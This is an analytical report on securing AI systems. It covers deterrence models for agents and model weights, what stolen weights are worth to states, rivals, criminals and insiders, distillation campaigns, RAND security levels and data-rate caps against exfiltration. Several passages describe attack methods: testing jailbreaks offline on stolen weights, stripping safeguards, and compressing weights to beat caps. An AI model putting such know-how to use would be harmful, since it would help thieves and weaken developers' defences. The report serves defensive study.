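| 1 | 2 | 29% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 29% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent's owner who is bad at finding flaws can make up for it by repairing them quickly, but a developer protecting weights can't.

The developer should still respond quickly to break-ins. The thief succeeds only when the copy is complete, so m has to cover everything that could stop the thief before then, including an alarm that cuts the connection halfway through the transfer. Frontier weights are large and take longer to copy, which gives the defender more time. A security team that takes a day to respond may be useless against a copy that takes an hour but very useful against one that takes a week.

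Developers can also lower r, for example by giving fewer people access to the weights, so that each unit of the thief's effort achieves less. Halving r halves the discovery rate needed for deterrence.

Attacks on agents can bring a lump sum too, as when someone copies a whole inbox. If a successful attack brings V immediately and then v per unit of time until the repair, deterrence requires

m ≥ r × (V + v/μ) / c

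Suppose V = 1, v = 3, r = 1 and c = 1. With a repair rate of 1, the defender needs a discovery rate of 4. Tripling the repair rate lowers this to 2, but even instant repair can't lower it below 1. Fast repair therefore helps most with agents that can't read or send anything very valuable in a single step.

A developer may also find it cheaper to tolerate attempts on its weights than to deter them. Majumdar and Chavan's result for a fixed repair rate carries over, so deterrence is the best choice if the price of discovery is at most cX / (2rV), where X is the defender's loss from a theft. In the example with V = 4, deterrence is worth buying at up to 1 per unit of discovery if the loss is 8, and at up to 10 if the loss is 80. Ebel and Mitra reach a similar conclusion. In their model, deterrence is always the best choice when the ratio of the defender's loss to the attacker's gain is high enough.

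Cheaper attacks also affect the two assets differently. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most companies' security plans rely on skilled attackers being scarce. A 50-person software company rarely faces an expert intruder, because experts have more valuable targets. If AI does part of the experts' work, c falls and the company may become worth attacking.

When c halves, the discovery rate needed to protect weights doubles. For agents, the product of the discovery and repair rates, mμ, has to double. If the defender already funds both, the cheapest way is to raise each rate by about 41 per cent. Majumdar and Chavan also tested a fall in c to an eighth of its original value, with discovery priced at 0.6 and repair at 1.2. The defender's best response was to spend only on repair and let the attacks continue. Its total cost was then 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it could invest only in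 discovery.

### Linking the signals from different defences

The race has a single flaw and a single defence, but a real company has to watch many places at once. An email assistant may read messages, attachments, web pages and calendar invitations, and an attacker can use any of them. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) studies how much it helps if a warning from one place improves detection in the others.

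Bono's model is a contest in which both sides invest in AI and neither commits first. The probability of a breach in one place is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests in AI, and h is how much the attacker's AI multiplies the strength of an attack. The defender's AI investment is d, δ is how effective each unit of that investment is, and s is how much useful information the defender gets from monitoring.

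The attacker's AI increases the strength of attacks, h, and reduces the effectiveness of AI defences, δ, because the attacker directs it at whatever defences the target has installed. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. In an invented example, q₀ is 50 per cent and the defender invests until δds equals 3, which lowers the chance of a breach to 20 per cent. If the attacker's AI doubles the strength of attacks, the chance rises to 33 per cent. If it also halves δ, the chance rises to 44 per cent. Investing in AI defences therefore gives the attacker an extra reason to invest in AI, because a defender without them has nothing for the attacker to erode.

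Bono's main measure is the arms race ratio, which divides the effect of one more unit of the attacker's investment by the effect of one more unit of the defender's. Before either side has invested, the ratio for N places of attack is

R₀ = αN^ρ / (δ₀s × (1 + γ(N − 1)))

A ratio below 1 favours the defender. α is the potency of the attacker's first unit of AI, and δ₀ is the defence's effectiveness before the attacker erodes it. The exponent ρ is 1 if a fixed team must divide its attention among all N places, and 0 if monitoring expands freely. γ measures how much a signal from one place helps in the others, where 0 means no help and 1 means as much help as a local signal.

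Suppose α = 1, δ₀s = 2 and ρ = 1. With one place to defend, the ratio is 0.5, so one more unit of attack does half as much as one more unit of defence. With ten places and no shared signals (γ = 0), the ratio rises to 5. Still with ten places, it is 0.91 if γ = 0.5 and 0.5 if γ = 1. When γ = 1, adding more places doesn't change the ratio.

Full sharing stops the ratio from rising with N, but the chance of a breach somewhere still rises. If each of ten places has an independent 5 per cent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent. Bono leaves out the cost of linking the signals, so the model can't show whether a company should pay to link them. The model measures investment in abstract units rather than dollars, so a ratio below 1 doesn't show that defence is cheaper than attack.

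Linked signals may still change which attacks people choose. An attack that moves through several systems leaves traces in each, and a defender who connects those traces is more likely to catch it. Bono shows that above some level of linking, the attacker does better with a simple attack on one system. The proof assumes that the complex attack is worthwhile when the defender links nothing and is not worthwhile when the defender links enough. It therefore establishes that a threshold exists but gives no evidence that real defenders can reach it.

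Even then, an attacker who badly wants a particular target will switch methods and keep trying. Bono's example is states attacking valuable infrastructure, and a state that wants a leading model's weights would presumably do the same. Forcing the attacker to switch would still help the developer if the simpler methods were less likely to work. But linked signals can't detect the initial compromise when it comes through a supplier, as it did in the SolarWinds operation. They can only help detect what the intruder does next, so the developer has to connect the traces before the intruder finishes copying the weights.

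### What the models leave out

In each of these games the attacker compares gains with costs. Ebel and Mitra leave irrational attackers for later work and suggest that defenders could plan for the worst case instead. An attacker who wants to embarrass a company or please a commander may carry on at a loss, and no increase in the cost of an attack would stop such a person. The defender can then only lower the chance that each attempt works, which is close to the problem in the Gordon-Loeb model.

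States may be rational and still hard to deter. A panellist quoted by Golden Gate Institute said that state attackers can already hit infrastructure at little cost, and that the need for intelligence about the target usually limits them. In the formulas, the attacker's cost c is then very low, so the defender cannot reach the threshold for deterrence. A developer could still slow such an attacker by keeping the layout of its systems secret.

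The defender also has to know who is attacking. Suppose a criminal gang values a model's weights at 4 and a state values them at 40, with r and c both 1. A developer that raises m to 4 deters the gang completely, but the state still has a 68 per cent chance of stealing the weights. To deter the state, the developer would have to raise m to 40. If it doesn't know whether any state is interested, it can't tell whether the extra money would buy a lot of safety or none.

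Threatening to punish attackers, another form of deterrence, has the same problem. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) studies a defender that can retaliate but can't be certain who attacked it, and finds that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. This is probably because the more aggressive attacker becomes the main suspect, which makes it safer for the others to attack.

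Finally, a defence can deter only attackers who know about it. Suppose the developer in the weights example secretly raises m from 1 to 4. The thief still expects m to be 1 and puts in the same effort as before, and the chance of theft falls from 50 to 20 per cent. If the thief had known, they would not have tried. Ebel and Mitra note that either side might gain by spreading false estimates of what a breach is worth, and a developer might likewise exaggerate its security. But publishing the details of a real defence could help attackers design around it, which would raise r. A developer therefore wants attackers to believe its defences are strong without learning how they work.

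## What stolen weights are worth, and to whom

A developer can't work out how much security would deter a thief without some idea of what the weights are worth to that thief. The obvious figure is the cost of training the model, since a thief who takes the weights avoids paying it. But anyone can download a free model that is only a few months behind the best ones, so for most thieves the training bill is far too high a figure. Stolen weights are worth whatever the thief gains by having them instead of the best alternative:

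gain = (benefit of the stolen model − cost of using it) − (benefit of the best alternative − cost of using that)

### What a thief gains and what it costs to use the model

Stealing weights can save a thief a large training bill, but only if it would otherwise have trained a similar model. Brundage predicted in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that training a model would soon cost more than Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment that reportedly cost the attackers about $1 billion. However, the cost of matching an existing model falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued and the price of computing power stayed the same, matching a $500 million model would cost $250 million after eight months and $62.5 million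 after two years.

A thief also gains time, because the stolen model is ready now and an equivalent may be months away. For a company that could eventually build or download an equally good model, this head start is most of the value of the theft.

Spy agencies may care more about privacy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to run phishing campaigns and rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic could see enough of this to identify more than 20 organisations the group was targeting, and it disrupted the operation. If the group had run its own copy of the weights, Anthropic would have seen nothing, and the group could have trained away the safeguards. Open-weight models offer the same privacy, however, so an agency would steal weights to get capabilities that open models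 lack.

Finally, the thief can study the model. They can try millions of jailbreaks or injected instructions on their own hardware, where the developer can't see the failed attempts, and then use the best ones against the developer's customers. Stolen weights can therefore make attacks on deployed agents cheaper, at least while the developer still sells that model or a closely related one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the research know-how behind them.

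The thief has to pay for computing power to run the model, which reduces these gains. An agency with a few hundred analysts might manage with a modest cluster of chips, but a company with millions of customers would need data centres. A company that would otherwise run an open model of similar size needs those chips anyway, so only any extra computing power counts as a cost of the theft. The thief may also get worse results than the developer. Brundage points out that an AI system includes tools and methods for getting better answers out of the weights by using more computing power, and a thief who takes only the weights has to rebuild these.

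### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a rival company would otherwise use the best open-weight model, which is g months behind the model it could steal. Each month of lead is worth $5 million a month to the rival, and the lead shrinks steadily to zero as open models catch up. If g is 4, the stolen model earns an extra $20 million a month at first and nothing extra after four months. The total is ½ × $20 million × 4, or $40 million. For any g, it is

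½ × $5 million × g²

The lag is squared because a shorter lag reduces both the size of the advantage and how long it lasts. Halving the lag therefore cuts the value to a quarter.

Now suppose the rival needs a month to get the model running, so g − 1 replaces g in the formula. It also spends $10 million on software, staff and extra computing power, and gains $5 million from studying the model. The last column below gives Ebel and Mitra's threshold, 1 − e^(−c/G), below which the chance of success is too low to attract the rival. G is the gain after costs, and c is the cost of each attempt, taken as $10 million, RAND's rough upper bound for a standard state operation. With a four-month lag, c/G is 10/17.5, or about 0.57, and the threshold is 44 per cent.

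| Open models trail by | Value of the lead | Gain after costs | Chance of success that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $22.5 million | $17.5 million | 44% |
| 8 months | $122.5 million | $117.5 million | 8% |
| 12 months | $302.5 million | $297.5 million | 3% |

If a developer used a $500 million training bill as the thief's gain, it would think it had to cut the thief's chance of success to 2 per cent. These inputs are all invented, but the effect of the lag doesn't depend much on them.

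Stolen weights are also worth less as the model ages. The rival gains $57.5 million if it steals them two months before release, but loses $2.5 million overall if it steals them two months after, when the open models are only two months from catching up. New and unreleased weights therefore need far more protection than old ones.

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. Its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, an open model, had matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it.

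Other evidence points to a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on public and private tests, suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show. If that were true of Epoch's average, the real lag would be nearly eight months, and the rival's gain in the example would be almost seven times as large. Four months is a reasonable starting point for estimating a thief's gain, but a developer shouldn't base its security budget on that figure being exact.

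### Four kinds of thief

The rival in the example wants a better product and will give up if stealing costs too much. Other thieves differ on both counts.

| Thief | Wants | Can use | Response to higher costs | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Private use in spying, cyberattacks and military work | The whole model, given enough chips | Weak for a top-priority target | Open weights or a domestic company's model |
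| Rival company | A better product or a head start on the next model | The whole model, though selling access to it openly risks exposure | Strong | Distillation |
| Criminal group | A ransom, a buyer or help with other crimes | A copy to sell or threaten to publish | Strong, because there are easier targets | Stolen access to hosted models |
| Insider | Money, revenge, a cause or a better job | Whatever a buyer wants, plus anything they can remember | Varies; the risk of arrest may matter more than the cost | Taking know-how to a new employer |

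The value of stolen weights is hardest to estimate when the buyer or thief is a state. A government may value a model for reasons unrelated to revenue, and Stuxnet suggests that some governments will spend $1 billion on one operation. Their main limit may be access to chips. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that restricting chip exports limits how much foreign companies can train and distil, and the same restriction would limit how widely a government could use a stolen model.

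Criminals can profit from stolen weights without running the model if they can demand money for not publishing it. Their gain then depends on how much publication would hurt the developer, which also falls as open models catch up. For criminals who want a model's help with other crimes, it is much easier to steal an API key, the credential that lets software use a hosted model. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, had stolen AI API keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The key gave them access to a strong model without having to buy chips or transfer terabytes of weights.

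Insiders can get in most easily, since they may already have access. A rule that no single employee can copy the weights would stop an employee acting alone, whatever the motive, while a higher salary would deter only those who want money.

### Distillation

For a rival company, the main alternative to stealing weights is distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading developers of closed models forbid others to distill their models (Liu 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*).

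In a letter to a House committee dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic added Alibaba to the list in a letter to two senators, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). In September, Anthropic said it had found further campaigns by seven laboratories in China. The table gives Anthropic's counts for named companies.

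| Company | Anthropic's disclosure | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Up to February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Up to February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Up to February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Letter to senators | April to June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | Over 23 million |

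The two Alibaba counts overlap, so it would be wrong to add them.

The US government has made similar accusations. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed "industrial-scale" campaigns on foreign entities based mainly in China, but Defense One (2026) notes that he named no companies. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies' report, calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

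China rejects these accusations, and PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that its embassy called the ones made in April "pure slander". China later threatened countermeasures if the United States used such claims to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that many people accuse the American companies themselves of training on others' data without permission.

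Large-scale collection probably happened. Anthropic says that it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and that the timing of the MiniMax campaign matched that company's public product plans. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence, and the agencies' advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

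How much the companies gained is much less clear. The number of exchanges measures their effort, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. Anthropic says its own research found large improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, including in subjects that the exchanges barely covered. But Anthropic wants the government to act against distillation, so it has a motive to stress the danger. Kratsios took a more modest view in his memo, saying that distillers can't reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International reports that he was still concerned their products could appear comparable on selected tests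 at a fraction of the cost.

Even a partial copy of a model can be worth more than it costs to obtain. At a hypothetical five cents per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million. The legal risk may also be low, because current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov's *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that a bill that would authorise sanctions passed a House committee in April.

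To a defender, distillation looks more like an attack on an agent than a theft of weights, because the defender can reduce the distiller's gain by closing accounts quickly. But new accounts are cheap. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group. MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend slightly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less to them. This would do nothing about conversations that a distiller buys from resellers, because the questions may come from ordinary users.

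### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

Distillers can't easily reach models that a developer keeps from the public. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 for a limited group of companies. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it can carry out cyberattacks (The Next Web, 2026).

A handful of users in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model without authorization on the day it was announced, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

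They had used the model regularly for about two weeks when Bloomberg reported the story, and they still had access. They reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment or of any effect on its core systems.

The group didn't take the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. But for someone who wanted help with one cyberattack, two weeks of access to a frontier model might have been enough, and they wouldn't have had to pay for chips. Perfect protection for the weight files would have made no difference, because the weakness was in a contractor's access to the running model.

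### Algorithmic secrets

Another way to catch up is to steal the know-how for building models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It includes methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently. The researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways attackers might steal it.

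Stolen weights are useful as soon as the thief has them running, while a stolen training technique is useful only for training models. The technique can improve every model the thief trains from then on, so its value depends on how much training the thief does. Suppose a secret method cuts the computing power needed for training by 20 per cent. A rival that would otherwise spend $1 billion on computing power for each model saves $200 million per model, while a laboratory that would spend $10 million saves $2 million. A criminal gang that doesn't train models would save no money, but it could sell the method.

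Secrets lose value as well. Some give an advantage for only a few weeks before other people discover them independently, while others may stay valuable for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. Someone who stole this method before it was published could have used it to improve successive generations of models.

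Many secrets are also easier to steal than weights. An important idea may fit into a couple of sentences, and participants in the RAND workshop said such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They judged that even amateurs could use several routes, including misconfigured systems and former employees.

Brundage concludes that protecting a large share of these secrets would cost too much, partly because employees take them when they change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more hopeful, at least about basic protection, but they agree that secrets are harder to contain than weights. They don't estimate what a theft would cost, so a developer can't use their study to decide how to divide its budget between protecting secrets and protecting weights.

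### Why guarding weights alone buys less

If a rival can turn to distillation or stolen know-how, blocking a theft of weights saves the developer only part of the loss. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $200 million in lost sales, but a rival who failed to steal the weights would distil the model instead, costing the developer $120 million. Stopping the theft then saves $80 million. If the chance of theft is 10 per cent, perfect protection against theft by this rival is worth $8 million. A developer that ignored distillation would overestimate that value at $20 million.

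Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of the Chinese laboratories it accused depends in significant part on distilling American models. If so, stopping distillation would leave open models further behind and make stolen weights more valuable. In the earlier example, increasing the lag from four months to eight would raise the rival's gain from $17.5 million to $117.5 million. A developer that shuts out distillers should therefore expect more serious attempts to steal its weights, and should spend more on protecting them.

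Substitutes for stolen weights matter much less to an attacker who wants something they can't provide, such as a state that wants to use a withheld model in secret. The state can't distil the model, because no public service offers it. If the state breaks into a hosted copy, the developer can still monitor its use. No open model is as good yet. Protecting the weights of such a model is therefore worth close to the full loss that a theft would cause.

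### Do the weights matter for long?

Brundage thinks weights are the most important thing to protect. In his view, secrets matter because they help people make better weights or get more out of them, and most computing hardware runs models rather than training them, so it matters who has the most capable weights. Weights are also practical to protect, since the files are huge and almost nobody needs direct access to them. He would count it a success if stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them.

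One objection to all this effort is that the weights it protects will be out of date within months. Brundage himself wrote, soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Epoch's four-month figure suggests that even free models aren't far behind. The objection is convincing for a thief who wants to sell an ordinary chatbot, because the stolen model soon has to compete with free ones and the thief has to keep the theft quiet.

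A short lead over open models is worth more to a thief who can do something lasting with it. If an intelligence agency spent four months using a stolen model to break into foreign networks, it might keep its access for years after open models had caught up. The average gap between models is also a poor guide to the particular abilities such an agency wants, because a model that is only slightly ahead overall may be far ahead at finding software flaws.

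A thief might also steal more than once. In the example with a four-month lag, a single theft brings the rival $17.5 million. But if the rival stayed hidden in the developer's network and copied every new model as soon as it was ready, it would keep its full advantage of $20 million a month, or $240 million a year before costs. This is plausible, since the SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for about 14 months. Finding and removing the intruder can prevent further thefts, even though it won't recover the first model.

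## What it costs to protect weights

A developer can probably defend its weights against criminals within about a year. Defending them against the most capable states takes much longer, because it requires special chips, secure buildings and vetted staff that no developer can get at short notice. These stronger defenses also slow research. Brundage thinks this slowdown is a greater burden than the spending on staff and equipment, which makes the total cost hard to put into dollars.

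### From good practice to special hardware

The lower security levels mostly consist of things a careful company would do anyway. At SL2, the developer keeps every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, hires outsiders to look for weaknesses, and applies basic protections such as email security everywhere. RAND (2024) reports that experts largely agreed on these measures and that many companies already used many of them. But SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

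SL3 protects the weights from insiders by requiring staff to work through software that lets them use the model but makes copying the weights hard. Sensitive actions also need approval from more than one person. The developer pays skilled outside teams to study its designs and code and then attack its systems. A researcher who wants to examine the weights in a new way may have to wait while someone builds and reviews a tool for it.

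RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) specifies 262 controls for this level, adapted from the US government's standard catalogue. They address 31 ways for attackers to reach the weights, all of which RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that developers could introduce them in steps over six to 12 months, but its summary gives no cost estimate. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 50 engineers worked on the controls for a year at $500,000 each, their salaries would total $25 million. The developer would also have to buy equipment and would lose research time.

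At SL4, the developer can no longer trust software to enforce the most important rules. It needs hardware that limits how fast data can leave, special devices on every outside connection, and four independent layers of defence instead of two. It needs the extra layers because a state may hold many zero-days. RAND reports market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million each. At the top price, one zero-day for each of four layers would cost $10 million, which is RAND's rough upper bound for an entire OC4 operation. SL5 calls for eight layers, but eight zero-days at that price would cost $20 million, or 2 per cent of an OC5 budget. The cost of breaching extra layers can therefore strain the budget of an ordinary state operation, but a top-priority one can afford it.

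Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this in 2024, although it wasn't ready for production. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial AI chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and the commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks.

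RAND says that SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity than the lower levels. A company might refuse to make them because it could lose its lead over a rival. Suppose it is four months ahead of its closest rival, which keeps working at its usual pace. If security slows the company by 10 per cent, it loses 1.2 months of progress a year and stays ahead for more than three years. If security halves the company's speed, it loses its lead in eight months.

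### What SL5 adds

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The standard is meant to defend against attackers in RAND's OC5 category, whose budgets can reach $1 billion.

Their design starts with an air gap, so the developer's secure network has no connection to any outside network. Within that network, sealed-off "weight enclaves" hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave stays within one building. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, and nobody can write and run code on the spot. Critical operations on the weights require authorisation from two people.

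The buildings follow American government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They are shielded against radio leaks and have no windows wherever safety codes allow. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, and two cleared people must be present at all times. The employees with the most access go through interviews and background checks, and accept restrictions on what they can do after leaving the company.

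The draft doesn't price any of this, and some of the largest costs would come from working under the restrictions rather than from construction. Every change to code in an enclave has to wait for testing and signing. Large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks, so training one model across several sites may become impractical. Customers can't reach the model over the internet, so the developer loses those sales unless it offers them a less sensitive model. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models do most of its AI research, and such a company could earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access.

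Money alone may not be enough to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also say nobody can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has tampered with.

A finished model is easier to protect than one still in training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that would only run trained models. The design uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND says developers could build such a facility today with proven technology, whereas its 2024 study judged SL5 impossible at the time. However, the facility would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Its designers are still asking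 for detailed plans and prototypes.

In an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, members of the team behind RAND's security levels estimate that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". They give no breakdown, but the figure probably includes much of what any large AI data centre would cost, so the extra cost of security could be far smaller.

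Whether SL5 is worth buying depends heavily on how much of the facility's cost is for security. Suppose the facility costs $20 billion and lasts ten years, or $2 billion a year before interest and running costs. If it cuts the annual chance of theft from 10 per cent to zero, the whole bill is justified only if a theft would cost the developer at least $20 billion. But if the developer needed a data centre anyway and only a tenth of the bill was for security, a theft costing $2 billion would be enough to justify the security spending.

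### Buying the option early

A developer that suddenly needs SL5 can't get it quickly by spending more. Chipmakers have to build security features into a chip before they send its design to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues say these features take years to develop. Secure buildings and a pool of vetted staff also take a long time to prepare.

The SL5 Task Force therefore wants developers to prepare before they decide whether to adopt SL5, aiming for a company to be able to put it in place within six months of choosing to do so. IFP makes a similar case and argues that having the tools ready doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

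Preparing for SL5 before it is needed is like paying for an option. Suppose preparation costs $1 billion, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the company will later have a model that needs SL5. Each year of running that model without SL5 carries an expected loss of $3 billion. If preparation cuts the time without SL5 from three years to six months, it avoids $7.5 billion in expected losses when the need arises. Given the 30 per cent chance of that need, preparation has an expected benefit of $2.25 billion, which is more than its cost. With these invented numbers, preparation is worth paying for whenever the chance of needing SL5 is above about 13 per cent.

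The six months are still a risk because a thief who copies the model during that time keeps it. The company would do better to switch on SL5 before it finishes training the model, which requires predicting how capable the model will be.

### A limit on outgoing data

One of the most useful measures is hardware that caps how much data can leave the enclave each second. Because the weights are so large, even an intruder who controls the software can't send them out quickly.

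Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the cap is one megabyte a second. Copying them takes two million seconds, or about 23 days. Suppose also that the developer takes ten days on average to detect a thief, and that detection is equally likely at every moment, however long the thief has been there. Detection times then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance that the thief finishes is

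e^(−t/D)

where t is the copying time and D is the average time to detection. Here that is e^(−2.3), or about 10 per cent.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 TB | Thief finishes if detection averages ten days | Thief finishes if detection averages two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a second | 33 minutes | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| 100 MB a second | 5.6 hours | 98% | 89% |
| 10 MB a second | 2.3 days | 79% | 31% |
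| 1 MB a second | 23 days | 10% | Below 0.01% |

Paying to detect thieves five times faster achieves almost nothing if data can leave at a gigabyte a second. If the developer caps the rate at ten megabytes a second, the same improvement cuts a thief's chance of success from 79 to 31 per cent. A cap also gives the security team more time to stop a thief who earns nothing until the copy is complete. If the team needs two days to cut the connection after an alarm, any copy that takes less than two days will get out, but at one megabyte a second the delay raises the thief's chance only from 10 to 12 per cent.

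A very stealthy thief could still steal the weights under this cap. If a developer took 14 months on average to notice the thief, about as long as the SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed, the thief would finish a 23-day copy about 95 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would require a cap of about 24 kilobytes a second. The formula also assumes that sending data faster does not make the thief easier to notice, though in practice it probably does.

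RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The effect of a cap depends heavily on what the model produces. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much data a typical user might receive each day. The table uses these estimates to calculate how many users could be served under a cap of one megabyte a second, if demand is even through the day.

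| What each user receives daily | Data per user | Users served |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 2.9 million |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 MB | 56,000 |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 30 MB | 2,800 |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 75 |

A developer can therefore put a tight cap on the data leaving a text model's servers and still serve a large business, but the same cap would make a video service unworkable. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce the final images or sound, so that little data has to leave the language model's servers. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest processing answers inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending them out.

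They don't specify the size of the cap, because it depends on the model and the attacker. They also note that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs to let through. A cap doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the guards and the two-person rule are still necessary.

### Smaller files leave faster

A thief can get around the cap by compressing the file. Compressing the two terabytes fourfold shortens the copy from 23 days to about six and raises the chance of finishing from 10 to 56 per cent. The developer can restore the original odds by cutting the cap to 250 kilobytes a second or the average detection time to two and a half days.

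Brown and colleagues found that thieves could probably compress weights well beyond fourfold. Developers need compressed models to run efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair much of the damage with further training. They shrank one small model about 16-fold, and it lost less than two percentage points on a test of general knowledge. In the example above, 16-fold compression would cut the copying time to about 35 hours and raise the thief's chance of success to 87 per cent.

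It isn't clear that frontier models would compress as well. A second, larger model lost more of its ability at milder compression, though it received much less repair training. The paper's abstract mentions compression of up to 100-fold, but the researchers extrapolated this from how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals in a larger model, and didn't test what that model could still do. A developer would be wise to allow for some compression when setting its cap, but there is no firm figure to use.

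Brown and colleagues also tested three defences. The first, extra training that makes the weights harder to compress, increased the size of the compressed file by only 3 to 10 per cent. In the fourfold example, a 10 per cent increase would lower the thief's chance of success from 56 to 53 per cent. The second regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. The team found that an attacker could undo this for a single layer with little effort, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.

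They considered the third defence, a hidden watermark in the weights, the most promising. It took a tenth of a second to compute for the layer they tested and survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. A watermark can show when and where a thief made the copy, which would help a developer sue a rival that sold the stolen model. It wouldn't prevent the theft and would rarely help against a spy agency that used the model in secret.

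### What developers have promised

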